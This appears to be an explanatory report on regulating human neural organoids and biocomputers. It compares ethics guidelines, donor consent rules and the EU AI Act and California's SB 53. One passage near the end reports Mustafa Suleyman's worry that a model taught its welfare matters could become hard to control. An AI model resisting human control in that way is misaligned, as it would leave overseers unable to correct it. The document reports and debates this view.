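China's science ministry released ethical guidelines on human organoids in April 2025. The Nuffield working group believes they are the first anywhere to focus on organoids, which would mean that neither the European Union nor Japan had an equivalent. The EU did fund HYBRIDA, a research project on the subject, from 2021 to 2024.

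The Chinese guidelines call for specialised ethics committees, and *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research* (Ishida, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) adds that these must include neurobiologists. Researchers must monitor the electrical activity of brain organoids for signs of consciousness and check the results against other biological markers. If research takes an unexpected direction, donors should have the chance to consent again.

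Ishida and colleagues also mention caps on complexity, but according to the Nuffield report the guidelines set no numerical thresholds, so a committee has to decide how complex is too complex. It also has to interpret the electrical recordings, and the research on premature babies' brain waves showed that a striking rhythm is weak evidence of experience. The monitoring requirement is still useful because it creates a record that researchers can reinterpret if a better test appears.

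English-language accounts of the guidelines mention embryo-like models and transplants into animals, but not computing. China's Civil Code could matter more to a company that sells biocomputers. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Ethical Challenges and Governance Strategies for Microphysiological Systems Technology* that the Code bans the sale of human cells in any form. If a court applied the ban to neurons grown from a cell line, nobody could sell a biocomputer in China with the cells already in it.

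### Three sets of proposals

#### The Asia Pacific group

The Asia Pacific Neuroethics Working Group met in Singapore in November 2024 and published its consensus in the paper by Ishida and colleagues. The paper makes eight recommendations, most of them general: basing ethical debate on evidence, planning for future capacities, comparing organoids with related systems, setting clear standards for consent, taking possible consciousness seriously, developing adaptable rules, reducing hype, and working across disciplines and cultures.

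The group's most specific proposal is that research on organoids with plausible signs of sentience should face something like the review that applies to animal experiments. Researchers would have to show that their aim is important, that the organoid is a suitable way to achieve it, that no better option exists, and that the methods are not excessive. The closer the tissue is to sentience, the stronger the justification would have to be. Organoids without such signs would face no extra restriction. Like Koplin and Savulescu, the group rejects an automatic ban even for sentient organoids. It leaves open whether to implement the proposal through a statute or voluntary guidelines.

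The paper urges particular caution when researchers connect organoids to computers, but otherwise mostly leaves computing out, on the grounds that the basic principles have to come first. That order is reasonable for a consensus paper, but it omits the application sold by Cortical Labs, which employs Brett Kagan, one of the paper's lead authors.

#### Asilomar

In November 2025 a group of neuroscientists, ethicists and lawyers called for a permanent international process to follow organoid research and offer guidance when needed (*The need for a global effort to attend to human neural organoid*, *Science*, 2025). Nearly 70 people met at Asilomar the same month to discuss what it might look like. The Transmitter's *What is the future of organoid and assembloid regulation* reports that they made no decisions, and that researchers agreed organoids were still too simple to require immediate action.

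The conference report followed in September 2026. Participants had agreed that the field urgently needs continuous monitoring, better communication with the public, and guidance that anticipates problems. They preferred a "light touch" body that would advise local committees over one with legal powers. Some proposed thresholds of size, complexity or function at which mandatory review would replace simple reporting, but nobody specified values for them. The report recommends a two-to-three-year process to produce draft guidelines, a monitoring system and a design for a lasting organisation.

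The participants asked whether computing with neural tissue needs separate consent from donors, what moral status a combination of organoid and AI might have, and how people should think about creating and destroying neural tissue just for computing. They answered none of these questions. The planned guidelines would cover consent for "novel applications", which could include computing, but the report does not list computing as a separate topic.

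#### The Nuffield Council

The Nuffield Council considers legislation premature, because organoids model parts of the brain and are too simple to suggest sentience. It recommends that tissue banks, regulators, funders and journal editors jointly write guidance for Britain, including a list of features that would trigger closer ethical review. It also recommends that research institutions, including commercial ones, keep a log of every neural organoid project.

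Of these proposals, only the council's starting list of features clearly covers biocomputers. It includes biological complexity comparable to that of humans or protected animals, research that aims to reproduce pain responses, and a connection to a computer that lets the tissue interact with an outside environment. An organoid playing Pong would have the last of these features. The council stresses that these features should trigger more scrutiny but do not mean the work is wrong.

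| Source | What triggers extra review | Who decides | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISSCR guidelines | Nothing, while the organoid stays in a dish | Local committees, where they exist | Written before DishBrain |
| National Academies, 2021 | No fixed trigger; greater complexity is a reason to look again | Nobody; the report is advice | Written before DishBrain |
| China's guidelines | Special safeguards for all brain organoids | Specialised ethics committees | Absent from English-language accounts |
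| Ishida and colleagues | Plausible signs of sentience | Left open | Largely set aside |
| 2025 Asilomar Conference | Thresholds that someone still has to set | Local committees, with international advice | Raised as open questions |
| Nuffield report | A list of features, including a link to a computer | Local committees, using shared guidance | Covered by the list |

Nearly all these documents concern organoids, but most working biocomputers use flat cultures. Ishida and colleagues argue that the two lie on a spectrum, because laboratories grow them by similar methods and some flat cultures have complex electrical activity. If so, it is odd to limit rules to three-dimensional tissue. A company could avoid such rules by growing the same neurons flat. That would do little harm at present, because flat cultures give less reason for concern, but a rule based on what the tissue can do would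 be harder to avoid.

### What donors agreed to

Most donors give what ethicists call broad or generic consent, which lets researchers use their cells for a range of future purposes that the form does not list. The Nuffield Council heard that a British form might tell donors that their tissue "may be used to create cell lines". A cell line can survive indefinitely, so researchers may use it decades later for something nobody had thought of when the donor signed the form.

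Whether this covers commercial computing depends on the wording. Three invented examples show how much difference it makes:

- "Medical research" would cover drug tests on a trained culture, but not a bank that uses the culture to detect fraud.
- "Any research, including by companies" would cover experiments in biocomputing. The bank would still fall outside it, because a bank that screens payments isn't doing research.
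- "The creation and sale of cell lines for any purpose" would probably cover the bank, though few donors would have pictured it when they signed.

In Britain, donors whose cells are turned into neurons normally consent to research on disorders or on the functioning of the human body, which does not include fraud detection. But the Human Tissue Act no longer applies to the cells by the time they are neurons on a chip, so a use could go well beyond what the donor agreed to without breaking the Act.

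Participants at Asilomar singled out computing as a use that might trouble people otherwise happy to donate. Some donors might have religious objections to "human-machine hybrids" or feel that computing offends the dignity of human brain tissue. Neither the Asilomar report nor the Nuffield report establishes what the donors behind Cortical Labs' or FinalSpark's cells agreed to. A customer who cares about this can ask for the consent form.

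Broad consent has several alternatives. Under specific consent, donors approve one stated purpose. Tiered consent lets them accept some types of use and refuse others. With dynamic consent, researchers contact donors again about each new use, perhaps through an app. Nita Farahany, the law professor who supports guidelines to protect organoids, told Prabhune that the field needs continuing governance instead of broad consent. An advisory panel of patients' families and advocacy groups could then judge uses that the original donors never considered.

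It is unclear which of these options donors would prefer. In a British public dialogue in 2017, some participants thought that limits on broad consent could put them off taking part. In a European exercise, most participants wanted at least some restrictions. Recontacting people is expensive, and many tissue banks do not routinely keep the information needed to trace a donor.

For computing, a separate box on the consent form would solve most of the problem. It would be easy to add and would let donors decide about a use that companies already sell. The Nuffield Council recommends something similar, that forms mention neural organoids and similar models wherever such uses are realistically foreseeable. Changing the form would not help with cell lines that already exist.

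### Withdrawing cells from a device that someone has bought

Donors usually have a right to withdraw, but it gets weaker as a laboratory processes and shares their tissue. The laboratory can destroy a blood sample. Once it has made and shared a cell line, it can stop sending out new vials but has little control over those it has already sent. The Nuffield report accepts that donors may be unable to exercise the right at all after this point.

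Unlike most products made with donated cells, a biocomputer contains cells that die within months. If a donor withdrew and the supplier destroyed its frozen stocks, every device would be free of that donor's cells within about half a year, without a recall. Customers who grow their own neurons would have to destroy their stocks too. Recordings of the cells' activity would remain, along with any software trained on them. A supplier could set out these terms in its consent form and sales contracts, which would give donors a more meaningful right than most donors of cell lines have now.

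Withdrawal matters partly because nobody can make the cells fully anonymous. They carry the donor's genome, so a customer could in principle sequence them and learn about the donor's risk of disease. Ishida and colleagues want consent forms to explain whether researchers will tell donors about such findings. A company that sells living cells would also need to forbid its customers to sequence them.

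### Who owns the cells and the profits

Courts have rarely given donors a share of the profits. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a patient sued after researchers developed a patented cell line from his removed spleen. The California Supreme Court held that he did not own the cells, although he could sue his doctor for failing to tell him about the commercial interest. Some consent forms now rule out any future claim.

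Claims of unjust enrichment, which allege that someone has gained unfairly at another person's expense, have had more success. In 1951, doctors took cells from Henrietta Lacks, a cancer patient, and used them without her consent to create the first human cell line. Her family has sued companies for unjust enrichment. One company settled, and in 2024 a US federal court refused to dismiss a case against another. Someone whose donated cells were used in a biocomputer would have a weaker claim than the Lacks family if they had signed a clear consent form, but might have an arguable one if the form mentioned only medical research.

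Ishida and colleagues also draw a comparison with the Nagoya Protocol, an international agreement that lets countries share in the benefits from plants and other genetic resources found on their territory. They find it striking that a country can claim a share for a plant when a person can't claim one for their own cells. The comparison is suggestive, but a single donor's contribution is hard to price, because Cortical Labs could probably replace one healthy donor with another, and most of a CL1's value comes from the chip, the software and the work of growing the cells.

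### Whether new rules are needed now

The best argument for waiting to write new rules is that nobody yet knows what they should require. There is no agreed marker for when tissue starts to matter morally, so a legal limit on size or complexity would be a guess. Laws are also slow to change, so a statute that named today's organoids could miss next year's technology, or restrict harmless disease research for years after everyone had agreed that the restriction was a mistake. Strict rules could also push researchers back to using animals, as Ishida and colleagues warn. Germany's national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, considers research on neural organoids in a dish adequately regulated and wants specialised review only for transplants into animals' brains.

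The best argument for acting now is that the technology may develop faster than the rules. The ISSCR has substantially revised its guidelines three times in 18 years, or once every six years on average. Biocomputing went from the DishBrain paper to a rack of biocomputers in Singapore in less than four years. Without a register of projects, regulators might not know that a threshold was close until a laboratory had crossed it. A scandal could then lead to a much cruder law than one written today. The Nuffield Council takes this risk seriously, even though it opposes legislation for now.

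The two sides are closer than this suggests, since hardly anyone at Asilomar or on the Nuffield working group wanted a statute immediately. The argument for waiting is convincing for limits based on sentience, especially for flat cultures, but not for rules on consent or record-keeping, because the case for those doesn't depend on what a culture feels. People are donating cells this year that companies may use for decades, and nobody can later ask them a question the consent form left out.

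Participants at Asilomar suggested that funders could refuse grants, and journals could refuse papers, if researchers ignored voluntary guidance. These penalties would be less effective for biocomputers than for medical research, because a company that sells computing time doesn't need grants or publications the way a university laboratory does.

Companies do need cells, however, so restricting the supply may be a better way to influence them. The Nuffield Council recommends that British tissue banks refuse requests from abroad if the intended use would break British law or accepted ethical standards. Banks could also refuse to supply cells for computing unless the donors had agreed to it. A company could avoid this restriction by recruiting its own donors, but it would then have to obtain their consent itself, and could tell them exactly what it planned to do with their neurons.

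## How those rules compare with the governance of AI

Most rules for neural tissue apply based on where the cells came from, whereas AI laws apply based on what a system can do or what people use it for. A company that trains human neurons to make decisions could fall under both sets of rules, but much of its work falls under neither.

The main AI law is the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and whose rules apply in stages. It bans a few practices, puts strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as ranking job applicants, and has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those for uses such as hiring to December 2027 at the latest.

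California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. It covers developers of the largest AI models and aims to prevent catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

| | Rules for neural tissue | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers oversight | The source of the cells, or the use of a volunteer or live animal | The system's use; for general-purpose models, also their capability | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training; the heaviest duties also require revenue above $500 million a year |
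| When review happens | Before donation or before a project starts | Before a high-risk product goes on sale, then during use | When a developer releases a model, and after a serious incident |
| Who reviews | Local ethics committees and tissue regulators | Usually the provider itself, sometimes an outside body; public authorities can inspect | The developer; a state emergency office receives incident reports |
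| Who is protected | Donors, volunteers and animals | Users and the public | The public, and employees who report dangers |
| What developers or researchers must disclose | The purpose of the research, often in broad terms | Technical documents for the authorities, instructions for customers | A safety framework and a report on each new model |
| Penalties | In most of the UK, up to three years in prison for using tissue without consent; no legal penalty for ignoring voluntary guidelines | Up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for banned practices, less for other breaches | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |

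None of these rules protects the cell culture or the AI model itself. A committee can refuse an experiment to protect a donor or a mouse, and an authority can withdraw an AI product to protect its users.

British tissue law and the AI Act also leave a gap in time between them, which is usually when a culture is trained and receives the pulses that might hurt it. The tissue law stops applying once a laboratory has made a cell line, and the AI Act mostly applies once a product is on sale. *Neurotechnologies Under The AI Act*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, lists exemptions for systems developed and used only for scientific research, and for testing before sale outside real-world conditions.

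### Whether a biocomputer is an "AI system"

The AI Act applies only to what it defines as an AI system or a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition of an AI system into seven elements. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. The table applies the seven elements to a neural culture with a decoder that engineers have trained.

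| Element | The Commission's reading | Culture with a trained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Includes "biological or organic systems" that provide computing capacity | Yes |
| Some autonomy | It produces an output that no person controls by hand or specifies exactly | Yes |
| May adapt after deployment | Optional | Not needed, though the tissue changes anyway |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | A developer encodes the goal, or people can deduce it from behaviour | Yes, because training reduces the decoder's errors |
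| Infers how to generate outputs | Developers used machine learning or encoded knowledge, and the system does more than basic data processing | Probably |
| Produces predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Any of the four | Yes, for example a predicted letter or a chosen move |
| Can influence an environment | Physical or virtual | Yes, for example a robot or a game |

*European Commission Guidelines on the Definition of an AI System*, on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, singles out the clause about biological systems as interesting. *A closer look at the EU AI Act*, from the IT company Conclusion, calls the clause far-reaching, because human brains also compute and an implant could make it hard to tell where the AI system ends. That worry is probably misplaced, since the definition covers systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy and nobody designed the patient's brain.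 The CL1 is a designed system, and its encoder and decoder run on ordinary processors, so it would probably be machine-based even without the clause.

Inference is the difficult element. The guidelines exclude software that only follows rules written by people. This does not exclude a decoder that engineers trained on labelled responses, because the European Commission gives supervised learning as an example of an AI technique. But they also exclude systems that support established optimisation methods, such as linear regression, and any system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule".

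The output of a reservoir is a weighted sum of spike counts, which engineers can fit by linear regression. A company could therefore argue that its reservoir isn't an AI system. A regulator could reply that the regression is only the last step and that the tissue does the complicated processing. To avoid the law, the company would then have to play down what its cells can do, which would contradict its advertising.

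The performance test could also exclude a culture only because its task is easy. For instance, a program with a table of nine numbers could handle the smell-tracking task.

A culture with a fixed decoder, such as DishBrain, is harder to classify. People wrote the rules in the encoder and decoder, so only the cells could be learning to produce the right output. The guidelines describe reinforcement learning as refining a strategy by trial and error, which is close to how Cortical Labs describes its cultures. But if the cultures' improvement was only a brief change in how the tissue responded, they arguably had no learned strategy. Neuroscientists haven't settled whether it was, and a court might have to decide.

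The guidelines also distinguish a system's objectives, which are internal to it, from the purpose its provider intends. The two can differ, as they did in the smell-tracking task.

Being classed as an AI system has little effect by itself, because the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. In Conventus Law's *EU*, lawyers at Linklaters call the law "inch wide; mile deep" and say the definition has little practical importance outside the regulated uses.

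Under the EU AI Act, a biocomputer's risk classification would depend mainly on its use. One that ranked job applicants would be high-risk, but one that screened payments for fraud, as Cortical Labs has proposed, probably wouldn't be, because the Act's high-risk category for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

California defines an AI model even more broadly, as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers outputs from its input. But SB 53 applies only above its training threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and neurons don't perform operations that anyone can count. For a rough comparison, suppose that a brain performs 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, the estimate given earlier, and that each neuron contributes equally. A CL1 with 800,000 neurons would reach the threshold after

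$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{18}\times\dfrac{800{,}000}{86\times10^{9}}}\approx 1.1\times10^{13}\ \text{seconds}$$

or about 340,000 years. All 120 units in Melbourne together would need almost 3,000 years. Computing power is a rough sign of what a language model can do, but a threshold based on it would never identify a worrying biocomputer.

### A customer abroad

Suppose a small company in Munich wants to sell a tool that screens payments for fraud. It rents human neurons in Melbourne through Cortical Labs' *Cortical Cloud*, a service that lets customers run code on living cells from anywhere. TechRadar's *What a deal! You can now rent human brain cells* gives the price as $300 a week. The company's program sends examples of payments to the neurons as pulses, reads their responses and sends a training signal after each one.

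#### The cells

Any review of the cells took place before the customer became involved. An Australian ethics committee can check a donor's consent under the National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research. Milford and colleagues note that the DishBrain team worked under the National Statement and the Australian code for animal research, but found the team's published ethics statement surprisingly short.

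The Munich company never handles the cells and has no legal reason to ask about the donor. In *Neural Organoids*, the Nuffield Council proposes a limit on foreign requests to British tissue banks. That limit would be easy to avoid here, because only code and data cross the border.

If the program ran on the Singapore rack instead, the customer, the manufacturer and the laboratory growing the cells would be in three countries.

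#### The experiment

No outside body has to approve the experiment. Germany's stem-cell law doesn't cover neurons made from an adult's cells, and the work involves no patient or animal. A university customer might have an ethics committee to consult, but a small company probably wouldn't.

The remaining control is Cortical Labs' *End User License Agreement*, which covers anyone who installs, accesses or uses the CL1. It allows only research and education, and it forbids "unlawful or unethical purposes", such as autonomous weapons. Customers must also follow ethical standards, including the "ethical treatment of biological materials". The agreement doesn't define that phrase or require approval from an ethics committee. If a customer breaks the terms, Cortical Labs can end the licence, and any dispute goes to arbitration in Melbourne. The seller, which earns money from the experiment, is therefore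 the only organisation with power over it.

The licence seems to rule out the Munich company's plan, since a commercial fraud filter is neither research nor education. Yet the cloud service's own page advertises "breakthroughs across industries from customer service to security protocols". A customer planning such uses would presumably need a separate agreement.

#### The feedback

The customer's program defines what counts as a mistake and sets which pulses follow it. The licence does not limit how strong the pulses can be or how long they can continue, and no outside body has to check them. Cortical Labs continuously monitors "neural health and performance", but this mainly shows whether the cells still work. If a culture could suffer, it might do so while its cells stayed healthy.

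Harris and colleagues recommend fixed stimulation limits, safety interlocks, and full activity logs for AI models that stimulate organoids. Their aim is to prevent unsafe timing and doses, but the same controls could also limit possible suffering. A cloud provider is well placed to apply them because every command passes through its system.

#### The product

EU law does cover the finished product. *Neurotechnologies under the EU AI Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that the Act applies to AI systems sold or used in the EU, wherever the provider is based, and to systems whose output is intended for use there. The Munich company would be the provider but probably wouldn't need approval for a fraud filter.

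If the tool ranked job applicants instead, the company would have to manage its risks, document how it worked, keep logs and allow for human oversight. The company would also have to assess for itself whether the tool met the requirements before selling it.

Living cells would complicate the assessment. The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, and a CL1's neurons last six months at most. Harris and colleagues argue that a clinical system would need full revalidation after any change to the organoid or the AI model. If regulators took the same view of replacing the culture in a hiring tool, the company would have to repeat the assessment at least twice a year. They might instead accept a standard procedure for replacing cultures if the company could show that each new culture performed like the last. Neither approach would cover the donor's consent or the pulses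 the culture received in training.

Harris and colleagues think it is unclear whether an organoid combined with an AI model counts as a medical device. That classification would determine who oversees the combined system and what patients have to consent to.

### Welfare rules for models and for neurons

Some AI companies have begun adopting measures for the sake of their models. In 2025, Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations. It also promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

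In October 2026, Business Standard reported that Anthropic would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models from 12 November. The ban covers only extreme cases and exempts research, dark fiction and ordinary frustration. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status.

Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. According to a TechSpot article from December, he also calls protecting their welfare "very dangerous" because he thinks a model that learns in training that its welfare matters will be very hard to control.

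Suleyman's argument about control doesn't apply to neural cultures. A language model can learn from text that its welfare matters, but a culture can't read, and limiting its stimulation wouldn't teach it to resist anyone. Even for chatbots, the argument is more relevant to what companies teach their models than to a rule for users. The argument about consciousness does apply to cultures, and many people would find it convincing for today's flat ones, but the evidence for it is different. Someone who thinks consciousness requires living cells could dismiss the welfare of software and still worry about neurons.

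Biocomputing companies have published less specific commitments. In the University of Melbourne's *Cells in a dish can play games, but are they aware?*, Lomax Boyd argues that the stepwise research proposed by Kagan and colleagues would help identify when a system deserves ethical consideration. Cortical Labs advertises the CL1 as an "ethically superior alternative to animal testing", but that claim doesn't cover how customers should treat the neurons. Spichak reports that Cortical Labs and FinalSpark both work with bioethicists, but doesn't describe any resulting rules.

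The agreement that CL1 users accept lists no signs that should make them stop an experiment and no method for ending a culture's life. Sending random pulses to human neurons for a week breaks none of its specific terms, though it might breach the undefined duty of ethical treatment. By comparison, tormenting a chatbot for hours can break Anthropic's rules.

Copying Anthropic's ban on cruelty would do little to protect cultures. The ban exempts research, which is one of the two uses the CL1 licence allows. Cruelty would also be hard to recognise, because nobody knows which pulses, if any, feel bad to a culture. A company could more easily enforce a daily limit on stimulation and require customers to justify exceeding it. It could not match Anthropic's promise to keep old models, because nobody can save a trained culture.

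### What each field could borrow

Biocomputing companies could follow the AI laws in checking systems while they are in use. Ethics committees mostly judge a plan before work starts, but a culture changes afterwards, and nobody can be sure in advance what it will do.

Under SB 53, large AI developers must publish a framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities and what they do about them. They must also report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days. A biocomputing company could publish a similar framework for its tissue. For example, if an assembloid began to alternate between states resembling sleep and waking, the company would pause stimulation, report the finding and ask for an outside review. This would be a practical way to apply the thresholds that participants at the Asilomar meeting discussed but never specified.

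AI companies could adopt the kind of independent ethics committee used in animal research. In many countries, a scientist needs such a committee's approval before causing pain to a mouse, whereas an AI company usually decides for itself whether to put a model into a seemingly distressing situation. A company that considers its model's moral status an open question has some reason to let outsiders judge such experiments. Companies run too many tests every day for a committee to examine each one, but the committee could approve types of experiment.

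Cell donors also sign a consent form, even if it is too broad, whereas most people whose writing has trained language models were never asked. Individual consent would be hard to get for billions of web pages, so AI companies could more realistically offer authors tiered consent.

Proposals for joint oversight are still general. Barros and colleagues summarise an article by Hartung and colleagues that calls for interdisciplinary frameworks and proactive governance of organoid intelligence. *Brain farming*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for acting early. *The legal personhood of human brain organoids* expects future organoid systems to raise the same legal issues as AI. It mentions the European Parliament's suggestion that highly sophisticated autonomous systems could become legal persons so that they can be held responsible for the harm they cause. For biocomputers, it would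 be better to make the company liable.

The Nuffield Council's *Neural Organoids* suggests that the British government and its Regulatory Innovation Office design flexible laws that could cover several biotechnologies with similar risks, though the suggestion is not specifically about AI. The council hopes this would avoid writing a new statute for every invention, but it doubts that one approach could suit them all.

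Regulators could also connect the two systems without merging them by requiring anyone who sells a product based on a biocomputer to keep a record of the donors' consent and a log of the stimulation used in training. An AI authority could check that the records exist and ask an ethics committee to judge them. The requirement would have to apply to every such product to cover the Munich company's fraud filter, because the AI Act's documentation rules mainly concern high-risk systems.

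### The case against merging them

Harris and colleagues think that worries imported from AI already distort the debate about organoids. They fear that laws based on capacities nobody has observed would damage trust, lead to unjustified bans and waste regulators' time. They would rather see effort go into protecting animals that clearly can suffer.

A merged regulator would also need expertise in both AI and neurobiology, which rarely go together. Someone who can judge whether a hiring tool discriminates may know nothing about stem cells. AI products also vastly outnumber biocomputers, so the regulator might give biocomputers very little attention. Cortical Labs, for example, has 140 units at its Melbourne and Singapore sites.

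A new law for everything that learns could also hinder medical research. Under the Commission's interpretation, an organoid that helps test a drug in a closed loop could count as an AI system. The AI Act's research exemption currently protects much of this work, but the new law might not. A laboratory studying epilepsy could then face paperwork meant for commercial software, with no benefit to patients or the tissue.

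These are good reasons not to create a single regulator or a single law. They are much weaker reasons to reject shared records and limits on stimulation, which address the concrete problems that Harris and colleagues want regulators to prioritise. A log of stimulation pulses would help a researcher find out why an experiment failed, even if the culture felt nothing.
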